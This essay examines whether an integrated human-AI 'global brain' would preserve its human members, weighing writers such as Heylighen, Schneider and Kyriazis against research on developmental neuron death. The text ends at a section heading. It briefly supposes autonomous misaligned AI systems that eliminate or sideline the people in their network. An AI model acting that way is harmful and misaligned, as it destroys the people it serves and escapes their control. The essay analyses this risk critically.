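# Do integrated intelligent systems preserve their components or prune them?

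## The argument that a collective intelligence would protect its human parts

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when those signals are strong enough, sends its own. The human brain contains tens of billions of neurons, which pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. A synapse can strengthen or weaken with use, so over the years some neurons come to affect each other a great deal and others hardly at all. Much of what a person learns is stored in the pattern of synapse strengths. By working together, the neurons in a brain can follow a conversation, which no single neuron can do.

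Groups of animals and people show something similar. A single ant is not clever, yet a colony finds food efficiently and builds elaborate nests. This is usually called collective intelligence, meaning that a group solves problems its members could not solve alone. The members can also be clever individually, as in science, which gets further than any single scientist.

Some researchers apply the idea to the whole planet. *The Global Brain FAQ*, which the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen wrote for Principia Cybernetica Web in 2000, defines the "global brain" as the network that all people form together with their computers and the links between them. Hyperlinks between web pages correspond to synapses, and no person or machine is in charge. Together with people's bodies, buildings and factories, this network forms a superorganism, a living whole whose parts are themselves organisms,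 like an ant colony. The idea is older than the web. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces it through the novelist H. G. Wells, the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer. More recently, AI systems have begun to join people as members of the network.

A brain feeds and protects its neurons, and most of the neurons in a healthy adult last as long as the adult does. If people are coming to resemble neurons in a planetary brain, a collective intelligence of people and machines might look after its people in the same way.

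### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are, or will become, components of an integrated intelligent system that also contains AI systems.
2. Integrated intelligent systems preserve their components, as brains preserve their neurons.
3. The system made of people and AI resembles a brain in whatever respect leads brains to preserve neurons.
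4. So that system will preserve people.

A component is a part whose activity contributes to what a larger system does. A system is integrated when its parts depend on one another so closely that it acts as one unit.

Several writers come near this argument, but none of those discussed below asserts all of it. Most hold the first premise, a few hold something like the second, and the conclusion tends to appear as a hope or a forecast supported by other reasons. The full argument is still worth stating because it is easy to move from "we will be part of it" to "it will take care of us" without noticing.

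If premise 2 is a law about every integrated system, premise 3 is unnecessary, but a single clear case of an integrated system that sheds its parts is enough to defeat the argument. If premise 2 is only a fact about brains, it is much easier to defend, but the argument then depends on premise 3, which nobody can assess without knowing why brains keep their neurons. A brain might keep a neuron because the neuron is useful, because a replacement would be hard to wire in, or because keeping it takes few resources. Each of these reasons may or may not apply to people.

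### What "preserve" could mean

Suppose a farm with four horses buys its first tractor. One horse keeps hauling timber on slopes too steep for wheels. Another, which used to plough, now only pulls a light cart around the yard and loses the strength and habit of ploughing. The farmer puts the third out to pasture, feeding it for the rest of its life without making it work, and sends the fourth to the slaughterhouse.

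A component of any larger system can be kept, reduced, disconnected or removed. A kept component goes on working, like the timber horse. A reduced one loses abilities or freedom, like the horse with the cart. A disconnected one survives without influence, like the horse at pasture, and a removed one is eliminated by the system.

The horse at pasture may well have the best life of the four, but it no longer affects how the farm runs. A person can likewise survive without participating, that is, without their judgement or actions changing what the system does. Someone in a good care home, whose children manage the money and whose doctors choose the treatment, can be safe, comfortable and fond of the place while deciding almost nothing. A collective intelligence could keep every human being alive to a great age in the same position.

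The conclusion that the system "will preserve people" combines two claims, that people will stay alive and that they will continue to influence what happens. Evidence for the first is not necessarily evidence for the second. The conclusion also leaves unclear whom the system would preserve, since it might keep humanity going while doing little to protect particular people.

### People as nodes

The most careful defence of anything like premise 1 comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, a paper that grew out of lectures in Lisbon and went online in January 2026, sets out what she calls the Global Brain Argument. It too has numbered premises:

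- P1: AI keeps getting smarter until there are one or more "hyperintelligent" systems. These may be savants, far better than people at some things and deficient at others, or superintelligences, which outdo people at everything.
- P2: At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet, it includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines, and it is a complex adaptive system, meaning that, like an economy, it consists of many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to events.
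- P3: People become "dynamical nodes" of such a system by wiring into it.
- P4: If P1 to P3 hold, the wired-in people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that wired-in people become part of a global brain. Schneider thinks P1 and P3 are already true. She is unsure whether P2 is true yet, because a global brain could have capacities that outsiders cannot see, but she expects it to become true within five to ten years if current trends continue.

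She uses "node" to mean any concrete thing that feeds sensory information into the system or computes something for it. A u-node, such as a humidity detector or a fixed camera trained on a beach, only sends information, while a d-node (the "dynamical" kind) also receives it and so is in a feedback loop with the system. A person can be a d-node just by using a phone, without a brain implant. On a social media platform, for example, the company's algorithms use data about the user to adjust the feed, which alters what the user does next.

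This makes people part of the system, but it does not settle what happens to them there. Being a d-node is a much weaker condition than being a participant. A person whose feed is tuned to keep them scrolling is in a two-way loop, because their clicks change what appears on the screen, but it would be odd to describe them as having a say in what the platform does. The loop can keep running while the person loses abilities and becomes, in the terms above, a reduced component.

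Schneider fears something close to this. She compares it to the (biologically false) story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water. People come to rely on chatbots for intellectual work, advice and companionship, although the chatbots make things up, protect privacy poorly, and may use persuasion techniques refined by social media companies. Each step is comfortable, but together they diminish human agency. She does not think the outcome is fixed. A global brain could be a shared encyclopedia of the sort Wells imagined, or a worldwide sensor system that warns of natural disasters and pandemics, though the same sensors would also suit a surveillance state.

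On her account, being part of the system doesn't protect people either. She distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which some organisation controls, from an autonomous one, which sets and pursues its own goals. She illustrates how the autonomous kind could go wrong with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips. She then imagines several such misaligned systems interacting in a network in which people are nodes. In this scenario, people are components of the network until they are removed. However likely the scenario is, it is coherent, so premise 1 can be true while the conclusion is false.

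Two papers support premise 1 on more technical grounds. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) examines how AI could go from roughly matching human abilities to far exceeding them. It describes one plausible route in which many AI agents coordinate into large collective structures, either by design or through a market. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) goes further and argues that the explosion is already happening, partly in "centaur" work, where a person and an AI system do a job together.

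Both make it more credible that advanced intelligence will be collective, but they don't settle whether people will be part of the collective. *From AGI to ASI* describes structures made primarily of AI agents. People enter in mixed groups, where the paper lists "intelligence and bandwidth asymmetries" among the problems to manage, meaning that some members think and communicate far faster than others. This makes it hard to argue that the slower members are indispensable. Premise 1 looks reasonable as a description of the present, but as a claim about the future it needs a reason for people to remain components, and the fact that they are components now is a weak one.

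Robert Wright's book *The God Test* (2026) describes a global brain made of both people and machines. According to Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain*, Wright starts from Teilhard's "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth made of human minds and their technology, and updates it for language models. In his version, the brain's "neurons increasingly consist not just of human brains but of AIs". Because each AI has absorbed a large amount of human writing, Wright regards it as already a brain of brains, and the whole as a brain of brains of brains.

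Wright does not infer that the people in a collective intelligence are safe. Wright thinks that steering towards a future that is good for everyone will take an enormous moral, spiritual and political effort, and that without it there is "an uncomfortably high risk of catastrophe". Wright's picture also raises a difficulty for premise 3, because people, unlike the neurons in a skull, share the larger system with a growing number of machines that can do more and more of their work.

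### From being a part to being a protected part

Heylighen, the main optimist in this literature, predicts in *Return to Eden?* (2013) that within a few decades the global brain will acquire practical versions of the traditional attributes of God: it will know what is needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere, supply almost anything at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. People would survive and participate, because the global brain would support them and challenge them to develop their abilities and create new knowledge. In *The Global Brain*, Heylighen calls this scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and offers it as a counterweight to predictions of doom.

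Heylighen's argument is a forecast based on trends and evolutionary mechanisms. He warns that, on the way to Eden, an over-connected network could suffer cascading failures and people could lose abilities through a passive lifestyle. The second danger, which is the fate of the cart horse, could arise even if the system's intentions stayed good.

The passage closest to premise 2 is in the FAQ of 2000, where Principia Cybernetica Web responds to the worry that AI might replace humanity. It argues that evolution keeps instruments that have proved their worth and reuses them as building blocks at the next level. On this view, the human brain is the product of millions of years of trial and error, so throwing it away would be "anti-evolutionary". The FAQ adds that something plus a brain will always be greater than just something.

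Evolution's reuse of tested designs does not protect the individual parts built from them. When evolution retains a kind of cell for hundreds of millions of years, countless individual cells of that kind die, many of them because their death is useful. An argument of this form might show that something descended from the human brain has a future, but not that any particular person does. The FAQ itself predicts that our descendants will modify and expand the brain they inherit.

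The formula about "something plus brain" also ignores the resources needed to maintain each component. A component is worth keeping if the system does better with it than with the best available replacement, by enough to justify those resources. People almost certainly met that test in 2000, when the alternative was a search engine. The same FAQ says humans will always keep control, because the global brain consists of what people do and would cease to exist if they stopped using it. That was also a fair description of the web in 2000, but it fits less well now that AI agents can write, trade and send messages on the network by themselves.

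Heylighen's fuller theory, if anything, gives premise 2 less support. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, argues that society is literally a kind of living system, and treats autopoiesis, or self-production, as the defining feature of life, meaning that a network of processes keeps producing its own components. A living cell, for example, constantly makes and recycles its molecules. Such a system maintains its organisation by replacing its parts. Applied to society, the theory predicts a lasting network that keeps producing people, but it does not specify how long the network keeps any of them.

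The superorganism also has an immune system, made up of the police, the courts and the army, which acts against outside threats and against insiders who stop following the rules, whom Heylighen compares to cancer cells. He writes that there is no reason in principle why the social organism should not tolerate harmless people who contribute nothing, such as hermits or the members of an isolated commune. This may be right, but having no reason to remove people is much weaker protection than a mechanism for keeping them. Heylighen argues for human freedom on the different ground that a network of people who all thought alike would be worse at solving problems.

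Optimists and their critics disagree about whether systems can evolve without anything being killed, as a conversation between Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson shows. In Heylighen and Wilson (2021), in *Glimpsing the Global Brain*, Heylighen describes a form of evolution "in which nothing gets killed". An organisation changes slightly in response to a disturbance and carries on, much as Belgium is still Belgium after an election. Wilson is not persuaded. He points out that most innovation in business comes from companies that fail and the start-ups that replace them.

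His deeper objection is about when a collection of parts deserves comparison with an organism. He argues that parts following their own strategies add up to a well-functioning whole only where there has been selection among wholes. Beehives qualify, but many ecosystems and primate groups dominated by bullies do not. Heylighen replies that a good deal of order arises from neighbours adjusting to each other, as in global science, but the two do not settle the disagreement.

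If Wilson is right, premise 3 is doubtful. Selection among whole animals shaped brains over a very long time, but there is only one planetary network, and it has had no rivals. Even if the comparison held, it would not show that the network would protect its human parts. Selection among wholes favours whatever makes the whole do well, and that can include getting rid of parts.

The nearest thing to the complete argument is the work of Marios Kyriazis, a researcher on ageing. Kyriazis (2014), in *Technological integration and hyper-connectivity*, reasons that computer nodes and neurons last longer when they are richly connected, that people are to the global brain as neurons are to the brain, and that richly connected people should therefore live longer. The claim is meant biologically. The unit that corresponds to a neuron is the "noeme", a person together with that person's presence online,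 and Kyriazis gives a formula for it:

N(t) = P · Wⁿ · S + L(t) · U

P is the person, W is the number of web pages connected to that person, and S is the strength of their online presence, which is the sum of scores for a consistent username, expressive content and credibility. L stands for the links at time t, and U measures how frequent, meaningful and repeated the connections are. Every term after P measures connection, not health, and the paper does not test the formula against anyone's lifespan.

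Kyriazis uses the comparison to derive a "Law of Requisite Usefulness", under which the time a system retains a component is proportional to the component's contribution to the adaptability of the whole. The evidence includes experiments in which stimulation helped neurons survive, and a study of a virtual world in which well-connected avatars lasted longer. The avatars are a poor guide to human survival, because an avatar "dies" when its user gets bored and logs off. Kyriazis concedes that it is still unclear how being useful to a network would make a person's body live longer. A year later, Kyriazis (2015) repeated the comparison for neuroscientists in *Systems neuroscience in focus*, with practical advice such as staying visible online and using one username everywhere, and noted that the benefits of these habits are not well studied.

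If components are retained in proportion to what they contribute, a component that contributes nothing would not be retained. Kyriazis draws this consequence openly. In this account, noemes that do nothing for the fitness of the global brain "are eventually eliminated", and a poorly integrated one can cause its human host to age and die early. So the one writer who reasons directly from the survival of neurons to the survival of people concludes that the system preserves people only if they are useful. If AI makes people less useful, the analogy suggests that the system would be less likely to preserve them.

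Softmax, a small San Francisco company that Emmett Shear founded with two colleagues, uses biology differently. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals compatible with ours. Softmax's *Align to flourish* contrasts two approaches. Hierarchical alignment means giving an AI system rules or a person to obey, which works until the rules or the person are wrong. Organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another come to share a goal, the healthy development and flourishing of the whole group. The main example is the body. Liver cells and muscle cells do very different things but, on this view, ultimately share the goal of the organism's flourishing. Other examples are packs, colonies, families and teams.

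Softmax presents this as a research programme. It trains AI agents in simple game-like simulations, hoping first to get small groups to align with each other, then to build larger agents out of those groups, and eventually to reach a scale at which the agents could enter organic alignment with people. The company never predicts that a human-AI collective would preserve its human members.

The prediction also would not follow, because the shared goal in the definition is the flourishing *of the group*. In a good family or team, the group's flourishing more or less consists in that of its members, so sacrificing a child for the good of the family would defeat the family's purpose. But a body can flourish while many of its cells die, and by this definition a cell that dies when the organism needs it to is perfectly aligned with the organism. Whether organic alignment would be good for people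 depends on whether the resulting whole was more like a family or a body, and the word "organic" could describe either.

### Which premise the biology tests

Biology cannot establish premise 1. Whether people are components of a larger intelligent system, and will stay so, depends on technology, markets and politics.

The facts about brains bear most directly on premise 2. Young neurons undergo programmed death, so the system that is supposed to illustrate preservation also removes some of its parts. Synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain removes connections but usually leaves the neurons alive, tests the more demanding form of the premise, because a neuron can survive pruning but lose influence. The best evidence for premise 2 is that most mature neurons survive for life. Bodies, insect colonies, and cells that have merged with other cells show whether the premise holds for integrated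 systems generally or only for adult brains.

Premise 3 depends on why a brain keeps its neurons. The energy a brain uses on its neurons, and the reasons it doesn't replace them, indicate what makes a neuron worth keeping. We can then ask whether a person in a network with AI systems would be worth keeping for the same reasons.

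## Programmed neuron death

Before birth and for a short time after, mammals produce more neurons than they keep. The surplus die by programmed cell death, in which a cell breaks itself down using molecular machinery it already carries. In the most common form, apoptosis, the cell shrinks, its DNA breaks into pieces, and scavenger cells eat the remains within a few hours. Injured cells often swell and burst instead.

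Programmed neuron death is part of normal development, and in some parts of the nervous system it kills about half the neurons. This is an obvious objection to the claim that brains preserve their components. The strength of the objection depends on which neurons die and whether the deaths eventually stop.

### Competition for a survival signal

The classic explanation is the neurotrophic theory. Its best-studied case is the superior cervical ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells in the neck that send long fibres (axons) to organs in the head such as the salivary glands. *Programmed cell death during neuronal development* (Kristiansen and Ham, 2014) reviews the work on this case. Around the time of birth, the axons reach these organs, which release a protein, nerve growth factor (NGF), but not enough for every neuron. Axons that pick up NGF carry it back to the cell body, where it keeps the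 cell alive, and neurons that get too little die. About a third of the neurons in the ganglion die this way in the first two weeks after birth.

Biologists call a survival signal of this kind a trophic factor. In the original experiments, Rita Levi-Montalcini and Barbara Booker injected newborn rats and mice with antibodies that blocked NGF, and the animals lost most of these neurons. Injections of extra NGF had the opposite effect. According to the theory, a larger organ makes more of the factor and so keeps more neurons, which explains how an organ gets a suitable number of neurons without any gene specifying the number.

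Kristiansen and Ham also trace what happens inside one of these neurons when researchers remove NGF from its dish:

1. While NGF is present, it keeps two chains of chemical reactions going that promote survival, one of which runs through a protein called Akt. Without NGF both chains weaken. A different chain, which activates a protein called c-Jun, grows stronger.
2. c-Jun switches on genes for proteins that promote death, such as BIM.
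3. BIM and its relatives bind to BCL-2, a protein that normally restrains another protein, BAX.
4. BAX moves to the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell's energy, and makes their outer membranes leak. A molecule called cytochrome c escapes into the rest of the cell.
5. Cytochrome c sets off a series of enzymes called caspases, which cut up the cell's proteins.

The neuron has to make some of the proteins needed for its own death, and drugs that block protein synthesis delay the process considerably. The process takes two to three days. About 22 hours in, restoring nerve growth factor (NGF) still rescues half the cells.

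In this account, a developing sympathetic neuron (the type in this ganglion) dies because a signal stops arriving, not because anything attacks it. It survives only as long as something actively keeps it alive, so the tolerance that Heylighen thought a social organism could extend to its hermits would not be enough.

The theory in its usual form assumes that every neuron has the same chance of surviving the competition. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *A cell fitness selection model for neuronal survival during development*, found that the chances are unequal. They studied the sensory neurons that respond to the position and stretch of muscles, which depend on a relative of NGF called neurotrophin-3 and detect it with the receptor TRKC. Before any of these neurons die, some have much more of the receptor than others. When the researchers reduced the receptor in a small share of these neurons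 in chick embryos, 80 per cent fewer of the altered neurons remained after the period of death than in controls. In mice, they labelled a sample made up mostly of neurons with plenty of receptor, and the labelled cells rose from 11.6 per cent of the population before the deaths to 20.9 per cent afterwards.

Wang and colleagues call this selection for fitness, but fitness here means the ability to respond to the survival signal and mature, not how well a neuron has worked. These neurons die before their axons have connected to the muscles, so they have not yet had a chance to contribute. Kyriazis's proposed law, that a system retains a component in proportion to its contribution, therefore does not describe this case.

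### The cortex is different

These examples come from the peripheral nervous system, which lies outside the brain and spinal cord, and the theory fits the brain less well. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, contains two main kinds of neuron. Pyramidal cells excite other neurons and often send axons to distant regions, while interneurons connect locally and mostly inhibit. Llorca and Deogracias (2022) report in *Origin, Development, and Synaptogenesis of Cortical Interneurons* that pyramidal cells make up 70 to 80 per cent of the total. The cortex needs the right ratio of excitation to inhibition to work properly, and researchers have linked imbalances to epilepsy, schizophrenia and autism.

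If the theory held in the cortex, neurons there should depend on a particular trophic factor. The obvious candidate is BDNF, the most abundant member of NGF's family in the brain, but removing it does not have the effect that removing NGF has elsewhere. The review *Cortical developmental death* (Causeret, Coppola and Pierani, 2018) gives a possible reason. The receptors for NGF and neurotrophin-3 trigger death when nothing is bound to them, but the receptor for BDNF does not, so a neuron without BDNF may be in no particular danger.

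Blanquie, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Electrical activity controls area-specific expression of neuronal apoptosis*, go further and write that the neurotrophic theory does not apply to the central nervous system. This is probably too sweeping, because in the fruit fly visual system a trophic factor from one type of neuron keeps another type alive, according to *The neurotrophin DNT-2 via the Toll-2 receptor regulates neuronal survival and morphology*. For the mammalian cortex, though, there is better evidence that electrical activity affects neuron survival.

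Blanquie and colleagues compared two neighbouring areas of the cortex in week-old mice, one that controls movement and one that processes touch. In the upper layers, the density of dying cells was about four times higher in the movement area, which was the less active of the two. When the researchers used drugs to make slices of cortex in a dish more active, fewer neurons died. In living mice, cutting off sensation from the whiskers increased the number of dying neurons in the part of the touch area that processes it. In one of the deeper layers, however, more cells were dying in the more active area.

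The timing of cell death seems to be set partly within the cells. In *Intrinsically determined cell death of developing cortical interneurons*, Southwell, Paredes and colleagues (2012) transplanted young interneurons into mice of a different age. The cells died at the age when interneurons normally die, regardless of the host's age. The researchers concluded that the deaths depend either on a program inside each cell or on competition for signals that interneurons supply to one another. This result is compatible with the activity experiments if a cell's age determines when it becomes vulnerable and its activity during that period affects whether it survives.

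### How many neurons die

Published estimates of neuron loss in the rodent cortex disagree. Wong, Bercsenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Pyramidal cell regulation of interneuron survival sculpts cortical networks*, counted a loss of about 12 per cent of pyramidal cells and 30 per cent of interneurons in mice. Wong's later overview, *Activity-dependent regulation of cortical cell numbers* (2025), gives about 13 per cent for pyramidal cells and up to 40 per cent for interneurons. Causeret and colleagues report 30 to 40 per cent for both types, as does a more recent review, *Mechanisms of brain overgrowth in autism spectrum disorder with macrocephaly*. Blanquie and colleagues put the loss at "up to 50%" of newly formed neurons.

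The figures for interneurons are reasonably close, but those for pyramidal cells differ by a factor of about three, even though both refer to the weeks after birth. This is partly because dying cells are hard to count. A cell shows the usual chemical signs of apoptosis for only a few hours, and one of those signs, active caspase-3, also appears in neurons that are not dying. Wong and colleagues avoided these problems by permanently labelling whole classes of neuron and counting the survivors at successive ages, which is a reason to give their lower figure more weight. Their count began on the second day after birth, so it omits earlier deaths. About one neuron in six in the adult cortex is an interneuron. If all interneurons die at the rate they measured, the cortex loses roughly 16 per cent of its neurons after that second day.

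### What decides which interneurons survive

Wong and colleagues counted cells and found that pyramidal cells died between the second and fifth days after birth and interneurons between the fifth and tenth. Because pyramidal cells died first, they thought the surviving pyramidal cells might determine how many interneurons survived, and they tested this idea in the rest of their study.

They first recorded interneurons in awake pups on day 7, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and looked for the same cells on day 8. Of the 171 cells, 18 had disappeared, and these had been less active the day before. But activity only weakly predicted which cells would die. If you compared a cell that died with one that survived, the less active cell would be the one that died about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

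They then changed the activity of the pyramidal cells by using a virus to give them an artificial receptor for an otherwise inactive drug. Depending on the version of the receptor, the drug either excited or quietened the cells. Pups received the drug twice a day from day 5 to day 8. At three weeks old, mice whose pyramidal cells had been excited had more interneurons than untreated mice, and mice whose pyramidal cells had been quietened had fewer. The same treatment from day 10 to day 13 made no difference.

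Another experiment increased the number of pyramidal cells in mice by about 12 per cent by preventing these cells from dying in the usual way. The researchers used mice that lacked Bak, a gene related to Bax, in all their cells, and deleted Bax in the pyramidal cells alone. The mice also had about 30 per cent more interneurons of the two main types, although the interneurons still had Bax. Deleting Bax in the interneurons instead, again in mice without Bak, increased the number of interneurons by the same amount.

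Completely preventing a 30 per cent loss should raise the final number by about 43 per cent, so the figures are slightly inconsistent. But the percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first count covered the whole cortex and the later ones measured density, mainly in one area.

The mechanism involves Akt, a protein that helps NGF keep sympathetic neurons alive. Another protein, PTEN, works against Akt, and some interneurons have unusually high levels of PTEN during the days when many interneurons are dying. Exciting the pyramidal cells lowered PTEN in the interneurons, and blocking PTEN with a drug let more interneurons survive. Input from pyramidal cells therefore helps keep interneurons alive, much as NGF does for sympathetic neurons.

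Later work has found the same kind of matching between specific cell types. Different types of interneuron tend to work with particular types of pyramidal cell, and according to *Pyramidal neurons proportionately alter cortical interneuron subtypes* (2026), pyramidal neurons promote the survival of their own partner interneurons. Most interneurons need glutamate, the main transmitter of pyramidal cells, to survive, but Wong's overview describes one group, the bipolar cells, that survives without it and appears to rely on serotonin instead.

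These experiments show that an interneuron is more likely to survive if other neurons are driving it during a particular few days. This doesn't establish that the brain keeps whichever neurons are useful. A week-old mouse has not yet opened its eyes, and its cortex is far from finished, so a cell's activity at that age can be only a rough guide to what it would contribute later.

Even the narrower rule has exceptions. Sreenivasan, Serafeimidou-Pouliou and colleagues (2022), in *Input-specific control of interneuron numbers in nascent striatal networks*, studied the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that receives many signals from it. Interneuron numbers there fall by nearly half in the three weeks after birth. One type of interneuron followed the rule, with its density rising by 24 per cent when the researchers made the cortex more active and falling by 18 per cent when they made it less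 active. Another type, which uses the transmitter acetylcholine, increased in both cases, by 17 and 14 per cent. The cortex seems to affect these cells indirectly, through other neurons in the striatum, so they do not simply benefit from more input.

### Cajal-Retzius neurons

The deaths described so far reduce populations that otherwise persist. The cortex also eliminates some types of neuron almost entirely, and the best known are the Cajal-Retzius neurons.

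Cajal-Retzius cells are the first neurons to form in the cortex. They arise around its edges and spread across its surface, in what will become the outermost layer. There they release reelin, a protein that controls how younger neurons migrate into place. They also affect how many new neurons form, how large each area of the cortex becomes, and where incoming axons go. The cortex could not develop normally without them, yet mice lose 94 to 97 per cent of them within about two weeks of birth, according to Causeret and colleagues.

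It was hard to establish that the cells had died, because they might only have become sparser as the cortex grew or turned into neurons of another type. Researchers ruled out both possibilities by giving the cells permanent genetic labels and finding that the labelled cells had disappeared.

Electrical activity seems to help most neurons survive but to contribute to the death of Cajal-Retzius neurons. Blocking it in a dish helps these neurons survive, although it kills many ordinary ones. GABA, the transmitter that inhibits most mature neurons, excites Cajal-Retzius neurons because they contain unusually high levels of chloride. Other cortical neurons also start out with high chloride but lose it after birth, whereas Cajal-Retzius neurons keep this immature trait.

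Riva, Genescu and colleagues (2019), in *Activity-dependent death of transient Cajal-Retzius neurons is required for functional cortical wiring*, tested whether the death of these neurons matters. They kept some of the cells alive in one set of mice by deleting Bax from the cells, and in another by giving the cells an extra potassium channel, which made them much harder to excite. Each method saved about 30 per cent of the labelled neurons, apparently the same subgroup both times, and left the mice with roughly five times the usual number in the fourth week after birth. The other labelled cells died by a still unidentified route that does not need Bax.

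In the mice without Bax in these cells, the surviving neurons stayed electrically active, and the pyramidal cells below them developed abnormally. The pyramidal cells' dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals, were more elaborate and had more of the small spines where excitatory synapses form. The pyramidal cells also had stronger excitatory currents but unchanged inhibitory currents, so the balance shifted towards excitation. In the mice with the extra channel, the pyramidal cells were normal.

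The harm therefore came from what the surviving neurons did, not from their presence alone. The silenced neurons still received signals from other neurons but no longer influenced the development around them, so they were disconnected in the sense used earlier. For the features that Riva and colleagues measured, this worked as well as removing them, although normal development does remove them.

It is unclear how the active survivors affect pyramidal cells. When the researchers used light to make the rescued neurons fire, they detected no response in nearby cells. The study measured the shape and electrical properties of neurons, so it does not show whether the mice behaved differently. Doctors have found persisting Cajal-Retzius neurons in people with some forms of epilepsy and some malformations of the cortex. This fits the results in mice, but the persistence could be an effect of those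 conditions rather than their cause.

Cajal-Retzius neurons are needed early in development and are harmful only if they survive too long. When mice have too few of them early on, pyramidal cells grow fewer dendrites and receive too little excitation; the opposite happens when some survive too long. When they die varies between brain regions and perhaps between species. In mice, more of them persist in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, than in the rest of the cortex. In humans, some of those that form late in development may last into adulthood.

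Causeret and colleagues describe another disappearing population, made up of precursor cells rather than neurons. The precursors of oligodendrocytes, the cells that wrap axons in insulation, arrive in the mouse cortex in three waves, and the first wave is gone by day 10. When researchers eliminated the two later waves, the first one survived, which suggests that competition from the later cells normally removes it.

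### When the deaths do not happen

Animals in which few neurons die are often not severely impaired, even though normal wiring may require the deaths of Cajal-Retzius neurons.

The clearest example is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long whose development is so regular that biologists have traced the ancestry of every cell. A hermaphrodite produces 1,090 cells, not counting eggs and sperm, and 131 of them die, most of which would otherwise have become neurons. When a mutation disables the caspase gene ced-3, nearly all of these cells survive, and the worms still move, feed and reproduce. Leon Avery and Robert Horvitz reported in 1987 that one of the cells that normally die is capable of working. When they destroyed its sister cell, a neuron that the worm needs for feeding, the surviving cell sometimes took over the sister's function.

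Mice without Bax have extra neurons in several places. At one day old they have about 2.5 times the usual number of sympathetic neurons in the superior cervical ganglion, and as embryos they have about 2.2 times the usual number of the muscle-sensing neurons that Wang and colleagues studied. However, many of the extra muscle-sensing neurons are shrunken, and sympathetic neurons without Bax also shrink when they have no NGF. Blocking death keeps these cells alive but doesn't replace the growth signals they lack, so of the four fates, many are reduced rather than removed.

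The effects on the rest of the nervous system are often modest. *Elimination of Aberrant DRG Circuitries in Sema3A Mutant Mice* found slightly more misdirected axons in mice without Bax, probably just because these mice had more neurons. *Neuronal Dystroglycan regulates postnatal development of CCK/cannabinoid receptor-1 interneurons* found that deleting Bax in otherwise normal mice did not change how densely one type of interneuron connected to part of the hippocampus. PUMA is another protein that helps trigger the death pathway. *BBC3 (PUMA) regulates developmental apoptosis but not axonal injury induced death* reports that mice without it have brains about 15 per cent heavier than normal, but their bodies are no heavier. *Neuronal cell life, death, and axonal degeneration* reports that these mice are born in the expected numbers.

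Extra neurons may also have less effect than expected from their number. Southwell and colleagues' transplants increased the number of interneurons in the cortex by up to 35 per cent, but the frequency of inhibitory signals did not rise in proportion. Either the circuit adjusted or many of the transplanted neurons made few effective connections.

Causeret and colleagues note that blocking cell death by deleting certain caspases can cause severe brain malformations in mice, but that the same kind of deletion has almost no visible effect in mice of a different genetic background. Caspases also have functions unrelated to cell death, so surplus neurons may not explain all of the damage.

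Failing to remove neurons generally seems less dangerous than removing too many. Deleting BCL-XL or MCL-1, proteins that inhibit apoptosis as BCL-2 does, causes massive loss of neurons in the developing brain. Losing just one copy of each gene causes severe abnormalities of the brain and skull.

Causeret and colleagues suggest that animals make more neurons than they keep because it may be more efficient to build a larger network than necessary and select from it than to produce exactly the right cells. Some of the cells that die may also be defective. By one estimate, up to a third of the dividing cells that give rise to cortical neurons have the wrong number of chromosomes, and such cells probably die. A system can have a fairly strong policy of preserving its components and still remove faulty ones. But defects cannot explain why nearly all Cajal-Retzius neurons die, or why preventing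 pyramidal cells from dying also saves so many interneurons.

### Construction and maintenance

Someone who thinks brains preserve their neurons has a good reply, which is that these deaths happen while the brain is still being built. On this view, premise 2 is about finished brains, and the deaths in the first weeks of a mouse's life only determine which neurons become components, just as auditions determine which actors join a cast.

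The timing of the deaths supports the reply. Changing the activity of pyramidal cells between days 5 and 8 alters the number of interneurons, but changing it between days 10 and 13 has no measurable effect. Blanquie and colleagues found fewer dying neurons in slices from adult mice than in those from young mice, and making the adult slices more active did not reduce the number further. When Wang and colleagues labelled muscle-sensing neurons after the period of death, the labelled share of the population stayed the same. In each case, neurons that survive a short vulnerable period become much less dependent on the signal that determined whether they lived or died. Most cortical neurons that survive this period last for the rest of the animal's life.

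The comparison with auditions is less convincing for some of the neurons that die. The interneurons that disappeared between day 7 and day 8 were already in the cortex and firing, though less often than their neighbours. Cajal-Retzius neurons died after weeks of receiving signals from other neurons and organising the growth of the cortex, so by any reasonable definition they were already components of the developing brain.

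So the reply works, but it narrows premise 2 to the claim that brains preserve most of the neurons that remain after a period of selection has ended. The argument about people then holds only if people, too, are among what remains after selection has ended in a network with AI systems. In a mouse, that period ends on a schedule shaped by evolution, and interneurons seem to keep to it even after a transplant. A network of people and machines has no comparable schedule for when its membership stops changing. As long as people are still adding new kinds of AI system to it and giving them work that people used to do, the network is more like a developing cortex than a mature one, and in a developing cortex neither arriving early nor doing essential work is enough to protect a cell.

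## Synaptic pruning and its counterpart in artificial networks

A neuron that survives the early weeks can still lose many of its connections to synaptic pruning. Pruning usually spares the neurons themselves, so it has more to do with how much influence a brain's components keep than with whether the brain removes them.

A neuron's influence is a matter of degree. A typical pyramidal neuron receives signals through about 10,000 synapses, so one that loses half still has about 5,000. A neuron would count as disconnected only if it lost nearly all the synapses through which it affects other cells.

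### From several nerve inputs to one

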